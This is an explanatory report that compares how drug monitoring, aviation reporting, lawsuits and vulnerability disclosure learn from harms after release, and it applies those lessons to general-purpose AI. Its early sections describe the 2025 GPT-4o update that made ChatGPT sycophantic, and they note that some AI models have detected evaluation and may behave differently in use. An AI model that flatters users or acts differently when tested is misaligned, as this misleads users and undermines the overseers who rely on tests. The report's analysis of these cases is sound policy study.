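# Learning from AI harms after deployment: lessons from drug safety, aviation, lawsuits and vulnerability disclosure

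## What does it mean to learn from harm after release, and how is the speed measured?

An ex post ("after the fact") learning system is an institution that collects evidence of harm once a product is in use and uses it to make changes. Societies rely on such institutions because some harms appear only when very many people use a product, or use it for years. Drug safety monitoring, aviation reporting and investigation, tort litigation, and software vulnerability disclosure are four such systems with long track records.

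Drug safety monitoring starts when a medicine goes on sale. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to a regulator, whose analysts look for patterns. The regulator can then require a warning, narrow the medicine's permitted uses or take it off the market.

Aviation has two channels for learning about safety problems. Pilots and other staff describe mistakes and close calls in confidential reports, which in the United States go to NASA, a space agency with no power over airlines. When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board looks for the causes and recommends changes.

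In tort litigation, an injured person sues the maker of a product for compensation. The suit can force the company to make internal documents public, and the prospect of paying gives other firms in the industry a reason to change their designs too.

In vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw in software tells the responsible company privately and usually sets a date for making the flaw public. The date gives the company time to fix the flaw but keeps it from putting off the repair forever.

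General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are those that people can put to many uses their developers did not choose. The developer trains the model and a deployer uses it in a product or service, though one company often does both. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and judged that the cycle from report to correction is not yet mature in AI.

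### Why testing before release misses some harms

Medicines show most clearly how the chance of detecting a rare harm depends on the number of people exposed, because regulators publish how many people took each medicine before approval. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) reports these numbers for 498 new medicines that the European Union approved from 2011 to 2023. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases.

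If a side effect occurs in a share p of the people who take a medicine, and n people take it in trials, the chance that the trials produce no case is (1 − p)^n. That chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,787 people, 3/n is about one in 600. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000 has a one-in-six chance of not appearing in trials of that size, and if a million people later take the medicine, it will injure about a thousand of them. Even a single case in the trials would prove little, since people also fall ill for other reasons.

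Trials can also miss harms that take a long time to appear. For long-term treatment of diseases that do not threaten life, the international guideline recommends at least 300 people who have taken the drug for six months and 100 who have taken it for a year. Trials that just meet this standard cannot show an injury that takes three years to develop. Trials are also getting smaller. Bouwman and colleagues found that the median number of people studied, across all new medicines, fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards, which leaves more harms to be found after approval.

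Testing can also miss harms from uses that testers did not have in mind. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's tests missed this. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and the company launched the update anyway. OpenAI also acknowledged that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year before.

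Interactions are even harder to test because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Two medicines can each be safe alone while one changes how the body handles the other. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, give the example of drugs that lower hormone levels enough to make a contraceptive less effective. Similarly, OpenAI's early assessment of its update was that several changes that each looked beneficial may together have tipped the model into sycophancy. Users and products also change one another. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time.

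Unlike pills, some AI models have detected that they were being evaluated, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, so a model's behaviour in a test may differ from its behaviour in use. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report similarly concluded that current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance.

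### The learning loop and its clocks

The learning loop starts with a harm and continues through detection, reporting, analysis and repair until the repair reaches users. Loop time, which consists of six intervals, runs from the first harm until most users have the repaired product.

1. First harm to detection. Somebody has to notice an injury and suspect the product.
2. Detection to report. That person has to tell someone who can act. Many never do, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cite evidence of low compliance even where the law requires a report.
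3. Report to signal. A signal is evidence that a product may cause a harm, strong enough to justify investigation but not yet proof. Analysts usually need several similar reports before they have one.
4. Signal to cause. Investigators work out whether the product was responsible, and by what mechanism.
5. Cause to design change. Engineers devise and test a repair, and somebody agrees to pay for it.
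6. Design change to uptake. The repair has to reach the people who use the product. Willis (2025), of Google's security research team Project Zero, stresses that a software flaw is fixed for users only once they have installed the update. He also describes an earlier delay, in which the maker of a component has a repair ready but the companies that build products around that component have not yet passed it on.

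Speeding up one stage of learning does not necessarily speed up the others. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that side effects were reported sooner after launch for newer drugs, but that this did not lead to correspondingly faster withdrawals. Collecting many reports is also not the same as learning from them. Staff of Britain's National Health Service filed more than 4 million incident reports in a national system set up in 2003, yet according to *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations*, long-running studies offered little evidence that care had become safer.

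One reason is that some learning is lost at each stage, and the losses multiply. In *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013) asked 303 Dutch safety professionals how well their organisations carried out each stage. About 65% thought their organisations investigated incidents well, 60% that they planned remedies well, 51% that they carried out those plans well, and 38% that they evaluated the results well. Multiplied together, these shares come to under 8%, which the researchers interpret as the portion of "learning potential" that organisations use. This reads too much into an opinion survey, because the share of respondents who think a stage works well doesn't measure the share of lessons learned. Still, a process with four stages that each work about half the time will work poorly overall. Evaluation was rated lowest, and in three companies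 that the researchers studied more closely, they found no case in which anyone had checked whether a remedy prevented a recurrence.

OpenAI's handling of the GPT-4o update shows a very fast loop in which the repair came before the explanation. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It explained the cause on 2 May, in what was still an "early assessment". OpenAI could repair the model first because it ran the model on its own service and had an older version to restore, whereas a drug company has no earlier version of a molecule to go back to.

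A loop can also start before anyone gets hurt. An incident is an event in which a product caused harm or nearly did, though individual laws define it more narrowly, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes gaps between the ways AI frameworks define, monitor and report incidents. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. According to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, the case for collecting near misses rests on the premises that many of them usually precede a serious harm and that both have the same causes. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, so near misses can provide far more to study than injuries do. If the premises hold, a fault can be repaired before it hurts anyone, but investigators may spend their time on the wrong faults if trivial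 slips and disasters have different causes. Vulnerability disclosure starts even earlier, with flaws that have not yet produced any event.

A count of harms is of little value without a denominator, such as the number of doses, flights or user-weeks, to convert it into a rate. Fifty injuries a week among 500 million users is one injury per 10 million user-weeks. Five injuries a week among 500,000 users is one per 100,000, a rate a hundred times higher, although the first product will probably get more press coverage. When reports of a harm double, the product may have become more dangerous, or more people may be using it.

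### Warnings, repairs and whole classes of faults

A design change alters the product itself. Warnings, restrictions and new training for users leave the product as it was, so they work only to the extent that people behave differently around it. Medicine relies heavily on measures that leave the drug unchanged. Onakpoya and colleagues list new label warnings, new contraindications (statements of who should not take the drug), letters to health professionals and, in the most serious cases, withdrawal. Withdrawal stops the harm where it applies, but 39% of the 462 medicines in their review were withdrawn in only one country.

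Repairs differ in how many faults they remove. A programmer who adds a missing check on the length of an input fixes one fault. If she rewrites the component in a language that performs such checks automatically, she removes all faults of that kind, including those nobody has found yet. Restoring the old GPT-4o fixed the problem in a single update. OpenAI's decision to add sycophancy tests to its release process covers later updates too, but a test can only catch the fault after training has produced it.

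Organisation theorists also distinguish single-loop learning, which improves a process within its existing assumptions, from double-loop learning, which changes those assumptions. Double-loop learning was rare in the Dutch companies. Drupsteen and colleagues found that considerations of time and money led managers to favour short-term actions, and that managers often left the more complex underlying causes unaddressed. Some of those causes lie beyond any single firm, which is why ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidance from a European safety research association, also covers learning through regulations and standards. A short loop time is therefore a good sign only if a nearly identical fault does not occur again soon afterwards.

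### What delay costs

A hypothetical product has 500 million weekly users, the number OpenAI gave for ChatGPT in April 2025, and causes one serious harm per 10 million user-weeks. The harm rate is invented and does not describe any real product.

A test before release would probably miss this harm. If a million people tried the product for a week, the chance of seeing no case would be about nine in ten. After full release, the product would cause 50 harms a week. The total number of harms over a loop is the weekly number multiplied by the loop time in weeks.

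| Loop time | Calculation | Serious harms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 50 × 4/7 | about 29 |
| 90 days | 50 × 90/7 | about 640 |
| 6 years | 50 × 52 × 6 | about 15,600 |

The three durations come from real systems but measure different parts of the loop. Four days is roughly the time from the start of the GPT-4o rollout to the start of its reversal. Ninety days is how long a company has, after a flaw is reported to it, before Project Zero publishes the flaw. If a repair is ready in time, the team allows 30 more days for users to install it. The 90-day limit was still in force in November 2026, according to Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*. Six years is the median time that Onakpoya and colleagues found between the first report of a drug's side effect and the drug's first withdrawal anywhere. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years. This measure ends with a withdrawal,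 not with a better drug. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* also records a far longer case, in which 56 years passed between the first reported death from phenobarbital, in 1929, and its withdrawal in Sweden. Because the durations measure different things, the table shows the effect of delay at one fixed scale of use and does not rank the institutions.

The total number of harms also depends on how many users install the repair and how quickly. If the repair is ready on day 90 and users install it at a steady pace over the next 30 days, about 107 more harms occur in that period. If a tenth of users never install it, five harms a week continue indefinitely.

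Warnings are weak repairs, but in this calculation they help more than that might suggest. Suppose a warning on day four halves the rate of harm, and a design change that reaches everyone on day 90 ends it. The warning cuts total harms from about 640 to about 340. Without the design change, the same warning would allow about 7,800 harms over six years. Each day saved on any of the clocks before uptake prevents about seven harms.

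### Learning and holding someone responsible

The loop depends on people handing over information, and many of them could be hurt by doing so. A pilot who misread a badly placed instrument is the best witness to the problem and also the obvious person to punish. If her report can end her career, she has good reason not to write it, and the designers may not hear about the instrument until somebody else misreads it with worse results. Companies face the same choice, because an internal memo that diagnoses a fault helps engineers fix it but also gives evidence to anyone who later sues.

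Learning from harm requires an account of what happened and how to prevent it, while accountability requires a finding about who should answer for it. Wei and Heim observe that these goals often call for opposite designs, and that systems built for both are rare. Reporting for learning tends to be voluntary and confidential, and works best under a body that cannot punish. Reporting for accountability tends to be compulsory and to go to a regulator, and anonymous reports make it harder for the regulator to know whom to pursue. One partial remedy is a safe harbour, a legal promise not to punish people for honest, timely reports or use those reports against them.

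Forgiveness does nothing for the people already injured. It also does little about a company that understands a fault but finds it cheaper not to fix it, because that company lacks a motive rather than information. Pressure can then come from a court award or from a corrective order, an authority's binding demand that a company repair, restrict or withdraw a product by a set date. Experience in other industries suggests that one institution seldom handles both forgiveness and pressure well, so Wei and Heim raise the option of two separate systems for AI: a voluntary one for sharing safety information, and another in which citizens' reports could lead a regulator to conduct an audit.

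## How does drug safety monitoring find a harm, and how long until something changes?

Medicines regulators collect voluntary reports of harm and can also order a company to change how it sells a product or to stop selling it. These roles conflict less than they might because the person who reports is usually a doctor or a patient, while any order applies to the manufacturer. Speaking up can still harm the person who does it. Bennett, Hoque and colleagues (2020), in *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers*, studied 18 doctors who had published early accounts of very serious drug reactions. Eleven reported some harm to themselves, including threats from manufacturers.

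### From a report to a decision

A spontaneous report is a voluntary notice, from a patient, a doctor or anyone else, that a drug may have caused a reaction. The sender does not have to prove that the drug caused the reaction. In Italy, according to *Pharmacovigilance workflow in Europe and Italy and pharmacovigilance terminology*, the report goes to a local contact person, who has seven days to enter it in the national database. That database connects to EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's database.

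European guidelines then set out five steps. *Signal management and risk minimization strategy* (Valdiserra, Mores and colleagues, 2023) follows one suspicion through all of them. The suspicion was that obinutuzumab, an antibody for a form of leukaemia, could cause a disorder in which clots form throughout the bloodstream and use up the substances that stop bleeding.

1. Signal detection. Staff at the Italian Medicines Agency and its regional centres screen a table of every drug and reaction that appear together in the national database. Software marks a pair if it has at least three reports and the reaction is unusually common among the drug's reports. On 9 December 2020 the staff picked out four reports on obinutuzumab.
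2. Signal validation. Experts read the individual cases and the medical literature to decide whether the evidence justifies further analysis. They found three more cases in the European database, all from clinical trials. They also found a plausible mechanism: the first dose releases a burst of inflammatory proteins, and inflammation can set off clotting. The Italian agency validated the signal in April 2021.
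3. Signal confirmation. One country takes the lead for each drug and has 30 days to decide whether the signal should go to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, the EU's expert body on drug safety. Italy entered the signal in the European tracking system in June, and Sweden confirmed it in July.
4. Signal analysis and prioritisation. The committee decides how urgent the matter is and which procedure to use. These patients had no symptoms and the disorder cleared up by itself, which lowered the priority.
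5. Signal assessment. The committee weighs all the evidence, sometimes with extra data from the manufacturer, and recommends what to do. In February 2022 the drug's official product information gained a warning and an entry that listed the disorder as an uncommon reaction.

The new text came fourteen months after the first flag, which Valdiserra and colleagues consider fast. But most of the delay came before the five steps began. The drug had been on the European market since 2014, and one of the four patients had the reaction in January 2018, almost three years before anyone flagged it. Doctors rarely suspect a drug after a single case, especially when the only evidence is a change in blood tests. All four Italian reports came from one haematologist at a hospital in Rome, and without that doctor the Italian database would have held no reports linking obinutuzumab to the disorder.

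### What the reporting ratios measure

The software in the first step checks whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than of the reports for other drugs. It cannot calculate injuries per patient, because the database does not record how many people took each drug.

| | Reports that name the event | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 12 | 488 | 500 |
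| All other drugs | 3,000 | 996,500 | 999,500 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides one share by the other:

(12 / 500) ÷ (3,000 / 999,500) = 2.4% ÷ 0.30% ≈ 8.0

The reporting odds ratio does the same with odds, meaning reports that name the event divided by reports that do not:

(12 / 488) ÷ (3,000 / 996,500) ≈ 8.2

The two ratios are close whenever the event makes up a small share of reports. If the drug were like all the others, one or two of its 500 reports would have named the event, but 12 did. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, roughly the range of values that are plausible given chance variation, runs from 4.6 to 14.5. The Italian agency requires at least three reports and a lower limit above one, so this drug and event would go forward for review. The minimum count matters because small numbers can produce extreme ratios. A drug with only five reports, one of which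 named the event, would have a proportional reporting ratio of about 67. Obinutuzumab's odds ratio of 213.6 was based on four reports.

The ratio compares shares of reports, not of patients, so a ratio of eight does not mean that the drug multiplies a patient's risk by eight. It would be the same whether 10,000 people had taken the drug or 10 million. It also depends on what else people report about the drug. If the drug also caused a lot of nausea and people filed 4,500 reports of it, the same 12 reports would be 12 out of 5,000. The ratio would fall to 0.8 and the software would not flag the pair, although just as many people had suffered the event. Screening complaints about AI models in this way would have the same weakness.

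Most adverse drug reactions never reach a database. A review of 37 studies from 12 countries found that the median share that went unreported was 94%, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, according to *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, which summarises the same review. At those rates, 12 reports could represent anywhere from about 70 to about 600 cases. Even severe reactions can go unreported. Canada had 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches, over six years, but its monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

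Uniform under-reporting would not change the ratios. If doctors reported 6% of every reaction to every drug, each cell of the table would shrink by the same factor. In practice, reporting is uneven because people are more likely to report reactions they have heard about. If news coverage tripled the reports of the event for this one drug, the proportional reporting ratio would rise from 8 to about 23 with no additional injuries.

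Something similar happened with rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, traced reports of heart attacks in the World Health Organization's database. Their statistic, a more cautious one from the same family, first crossed its threshold of two in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. It had reached 48 by 2006, when patients were no longer taking the drug. About 93% of the 2,422 reports concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but that people reported only after the warnings.

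### From suspicion to proof

Because the ratios can mislead in both directions, the decision depends largely on reviewers reading individual cases. They ask whether the reaction began at a plausible time after the dose, stopped when the patient stopped the drug, and came back when the patient started again. They also look for another explanation, such as the patient's underlying disease or a second medicine.

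*Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) examined 172 signals that the EU committee had assessed between 2012 and 2016, to find what predicted a change in product information. Of these, 101 led to new product information and 71 were closed without action. Signals with a plausible biological mechanism had about four times the odds of leading to a change. The lack of one could also count against a signal. For example, the committee rejected a suspected link between two antibody drugs and brain tumours partly because such large molecules were unlikely to pass from the blood into the brain.

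Disproportionate reporting made no detectable difference to whether a signal led to a change. Changes followed 56% of the signals that had it and 60% of those that did not. Insani and colleagues looked only at signals that had already reached the committee, so this does not make the statistic useless. The result suggests that a high ratio is a reason to start a review but has little influence once someone has examined the evidence.

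Ideally, the next step would be a confirmatory study comparing people who took the drug with people who did not, or the same people at different times. Medical records make this possible without waiting for anyone to report a harm. Norén, Donegan and colleagues, who include staff of European and American regulators, found in *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (2025) that most organisations still rely mainly on case reports and existing evidence. They cite a review of more than 2,400 signals from 1986 to 2019, in which only 2.9% rested on epidemiological data. Most of the studies behind that 2.9% examined suspicions first raised elsewhere.

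Uptake has been slow partly because records produce many false alarms. Norén and colleagues describe a pilot study in British primary care records that generated around 500 statistical signals. Reviewers closed more than 400 at validation, and the rest revealed no new adverse reactions.

Coste, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators*, measured the trade-off more precisely. They checked whether patients had more health problems in the 30 days after an antibiotic prescription than at other times, and compared the results with the side effects already on the drugs' labels. Where there were enough data, the method found 57% of the known side effects and correctly cleared 77% of the drug and health problem pairs used as controls. Adding a comparison with another antibiotic raised the share of controls correctly cleared to as much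 as 89%, but cut the share of known side effects found to 18%. In data from 1997 and 1998, the method also picked out five reactions that labels did not yet mention, so it can sometimes find side effects early.

Regulators often act without a published confirmatory study. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) tracked safety signals at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and looked in detail at those from 2014 and 2015. Relevant research existed for 57 resolved signals, but at least one study supported the agency's decision in only 17. Either the FDA has evidence that it does not publish, or it is willing to change a label on fairly weak evidence. Acting on weak evidence would be defensible for a warning with few drawbacks, but much less so for a withdrawal that takes away a drug some patients need.

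### How long action takes

According to the same research, the FDA published 603 potential signals from its reporting database between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 it had resolved 413 of them, including 93% of those at least three years old. Of the resolved signals, 78% led to regulatory action. These figures show that the agency eventually resolves most signals, but they do not include a typical time from signal to decision.

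The time FDA takes to act after listing a suspected harm varies widely. Its October–December 2022 list includes severe allergic reactions to the HIV drug cabotegravir, and the label changed in February 2023. Its January–March 2021 list includes allergic reactions to flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire, and that label changed in September 2021. But the October–December 2023 list includes a suspected link between acetaminophen (paracetamol) and a build-up of acid in the blood, and in March 2026 the agency was still deciding whether to act. Both quick cases involved allergic reactions, which usually happen soon enough after a dose for a doctor to connect them to the drug.

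The longest record of the most serious harms is a review of 462 withdrawn medicines by Onakpoya and colleagues. They searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, reference books and medical databases for prescription medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of side effects. For each medicine, they recorded the years of its launch, the first report of the reaction in the literature, and the first withdrawal in any country. The table gives the median in years, with the range of the middle half in brackets.

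| Interval | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

The apparent improvement for newer drugs is partly an artefact of the review's search ending in 2014. A drug launched in 2000 could be included only if it was withdrawn within 14 years, whereas a drug launched in 1950 could have taken 60. Most of the improvement came from harms being reported sooner, not from faster action on the reports. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that regulators struggled to establish whether a drug had caused the harm and were inconsistent about acting. However, from 1985 onwards, over 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half for the whole period.

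The evidence for these withdrawals was usually weak. Case reports were the best evidence available for 71% of them. That share fell to 35% for drugs launched from 2000 to 2008, though that group includes only 26 drugs. Better evidence takes time to gather, which may explain part of the wait.

Other samples give different durations, mainly because they measure different things. *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) found that 22 of the 528 new drugs Canada approved from 1990 to 2009 left the market, after a median of three and a half years on sale. Bennett and colleagues deliberately chose drugs with huge sales and many injured patients, so their results show how bad the delays can get rather than how long they usually are. They found a median of seven and a half years from approval to the first published report, and another seven and a half until a prominent warning, where one followed.

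A 2007 law strengthened the FDA's surveillance and let it demand further studies of drugs already on sale, which seems to have sped up safety actions somewhat. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) compared drugs approved before and after the law took effect. Among those that were withdrawn or received a new boxed warning or public safety notice within five years of approval, the median time to the first such action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. Across all 560 drugs in the study, the estimate also pointed towards faster action, but the difference was not statistically significant.

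### Rofecoxib and the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

Rofecoxib was withdrawn more than four years after strong evidence of harm emerged. It went on sale in May 1999, and more than 80 million people used it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

The first clear warning came from a clinical trial rather than spontaneous reports. In the trial, described in *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. Patadia and colleagues give the rates of cardiovascular events, mostly heart attacks, as 0.5% with rofecoxib and 0.1% with naproxen. The FDA received these results in June 2000. Because the trial had no placebo group, it couldn't show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing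 them, as aspirin does. The trial's investigators favoured the second explanation, but naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks to account for the whole difference.

In February 2001, FDA staff prepared two reports on possible cardiovascular reactions to rofecoxib, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Outside scientists urged the agency to demand further safety trials, but it required only new precautions on the label, which appeared in April 2002. It remained unclear whether the drug caused such reactions until September 2004, when a placebo-controlled trial testing whether it prevented growths in the bowel found more heart attacks and strokes in the rofecoxib group after 18 months of treatment. The manufacturer withdrew the drug that month.

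Medical records could probably have settled the question sooner. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British records to compare patients' use of rofecoxib just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with their use in earlier periods. The association was visible with two years of data, which would have been in 2001. Patadia and colleagues found it in other European records from 2000, though their method did not correct for other differences between users and non-users. But both teams already knew which drug and which harm to look for. An analyst in 2001 would have had to search across thousands of drugs and hundreds of possible harms, and such searches produce false alarms.

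The Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine took a very different course after the FDA authorised it on 27 February 2021 (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021, *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*). Forty-five days later, on 13 April, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, recommended pausing its use. They had six reports of a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain, combined with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) puts the number of doses at more than 6.8 million, so the known rate was below one per million doses.

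Six cases were enough because the condition was so unusual. Low platelets normally make bleeding more likely, so doctors notice when a patient has both low platelets and a dangerous clot, and these cases clustered soon after vaccination. The harm from rofecoxib was far more common than the harm from the vaccine, but it was harder to see because heart attacks were already common, and one in an older person with arthritis did not stand out. At the rates in the rofecoxib trial, a doctor with 200 patients on the drug would have seen about one heart attack over the length of the trial, and would have had no reason to blame the drug.

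Other factors also made the vaccine's harm easier to find and act on. Health authorities counted doses, so officials could estimate from the start how often the clots occurred. European doctors had already described similar clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which also uses an adenovirus to carry its genetic instructions, so American doctors and officials knew what to look for. The agencies could also pause vaccination for ten days without committing to withdraw the vaccine. Two other vaccines were in use in the United States, but patients on rofecoxib could have switched to other painkillers too, so the availability of alternatives may not explain much of the difference.

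The six reports understated the problem. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) used a broader definition and counted 54 confirmed cases of clotting with low platelets among people vaccinated by the end of August. Thirty-nine of the 54 had received the vaccine before the pause. Waiting for a reliable estimate of the rate would have delayed the pause, and more people would have been injured.

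### One database, in real time

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched a single database for adverse event reports, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. The FDA says it had previously processed about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, at a cost of about $37 million. The new system began with drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, and the agency planned to add medical devices, other foods and tobacco products by the end of May. The system publishes reports as they come in, instead of quarterly as before.

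Quicker publication mainly helps outsiders, who can now look for patterns up to three months sooner. FDA's own staff did not depend on the quarterly releases, and they still have to examine the reports and evaluate each signal. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* says the agency will keep publishing its list of signals every quarter. A drug's appearance on that list still does not mean the agency has found that the drug caused the harm. The Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy (CIDRAP), in *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, says it is unclear how anyone will check the credibility of reports that appear in real time.

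Getting reports in sooner would bring a larger gain. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* estimates that the statistical signal for severe muscle breakdown caused by rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, would have appeared four to seven months earlier if the FDA had received every report within 15 days of the reaction. Simpler reporting forms may bring some of that gain. But reactions that doctors never report would still be missing from any database, and the number of people who took each drug has to come from another source.

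### Why the usual result is a new label

Of the 322 FDA signals that led to regulatory action, 319 led to a change in the label. Withdrawals are rare. The 222 new drugs that the agency approved from 2001 to 2010 later had three withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label) and 59 safety announcements (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*).

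Label changes are the most common response because changing a drug's molecule makes it a different drug, which needs its own trials and may have its own undiscovered side effects. The harm also often comes from the same action as the benefit. Valdiserra and colleagues suspected this of obinutuzumab, whose effect on the immune system may both treat the leukaemia and set off the clotting. Manufacturers can sometimes change the formulation or packaging instead. Some of the drugs in the review by Onakpoya and colleagues came back in safer formulations, and the FDA's list for late 2023 includes two injectable heart drugs whose containers looked too much alike, which a new design could fix. In most cases, though, the regulator can change only who takes the drug, at what dose and with what precautions.

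That leaves the outcome to doctors and patients, who may not read the new text or may decide the benefit is worth the risk. Canada issued a serious warning about rofecoxib in April 2002, but in 2003 it was still the country's tenth most prescribed medicine, according to Lexchin. Half of the 22 drugs in his study had such a warning before withdrawal, and the median time from that warning to withdrawal was 329 days. The vaccine did not change either, and 15 of the 54 people with confirmed clotting received it after the pause, when the risk was public knowledge.

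## How do aviation reports and accident investigations change aircraft and procedures?

Engineers can replace one part of an aircraft and keep the rest, so repairs can address harms more often in aviation than in medicine. Several aviation organizations also share work that a medicines regulator does alone. In the United States, airlines collect their own reports and flight data, and NASA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also gather safety information. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and manufacturers and runs air traffic control, can order the whole industry to make changes.

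### A trap that one airline already knew about

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, were descending towards Dulles Airport, west of Washington. A controller cleared them for the approach when they reached 7,000 feet, according to FAA's *Boeing 727-231*. The crew thought this allowed them to descend straight to 1,800 feet, the lowest altitude for the final part of the approach. The controller assumed that they would keep themselves clear of the mountains. According to Werfelman (2024), the aircraft was in cloud when a horn connected to the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, sounded at 100 feet. The horn sounded again six seconds later, and the aircraft immediately hit Mount Weather, 25 nautical miles from the airport. All 92 people on board died.

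About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. Flying's *ASRS* traces the national reporting system to the industry's lack of a regular way to share such lessons.

The crash also led the FAA to clarify who was responsible for altitude during an approach, and to require ground-proximity warning equipment on large airliners. Flight 514's horn responded only to the height above the ground directly below, so it gave the crew only a few seconds' warning of the mountainside. A ground-proximity system also measures how quickly the ground is getting closer, so it can sound earlier. Later versions compare the aircraft's position with a stored map and can warn of a mountain ahead. These warnings can save a crew that has flown too low for any reason, including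 reasons that clearer wording would not address.

### How NASA keeps reports away from the regulator

The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to another organisation. In August 1975, NASA agreed to run what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA still funds. People have filed more than 1.5 million reports since the system opened in April 1976, according to Boldmethod, a flight-training website.

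Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else may report a hazard or a mistake on a form that has a strip for their name and contact details. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA staff handle these reports. They first check whether a report describes a crime or an accident. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached. For all other reports, they can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and return it to the reporter as proof of filing, without keeping a copy.

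Staff also delete any other details that could identify the reporter or the people in the report. NASA (2021) says they remove company names too. After removing these details, they alert the FAA to any urgent hazard. They also publish periodic findings for the industry and the public. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. However, analysts cannot ask the reporter new questions after the strip has been returned.

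The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA promises not to seek these reports or use them to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation in some other way, such as from radar, it will also waive any fine or licence suspension, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person lacks the necessary skill or qualifications;
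- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still record a finding that the person broke the rules. A pilot who strays into restricted airspace by mistake and reports it three days later may therefore have a violation on record, but will keep flying and pay no fine. The waiver does not cover a pilot who entered the airspace on purpose.

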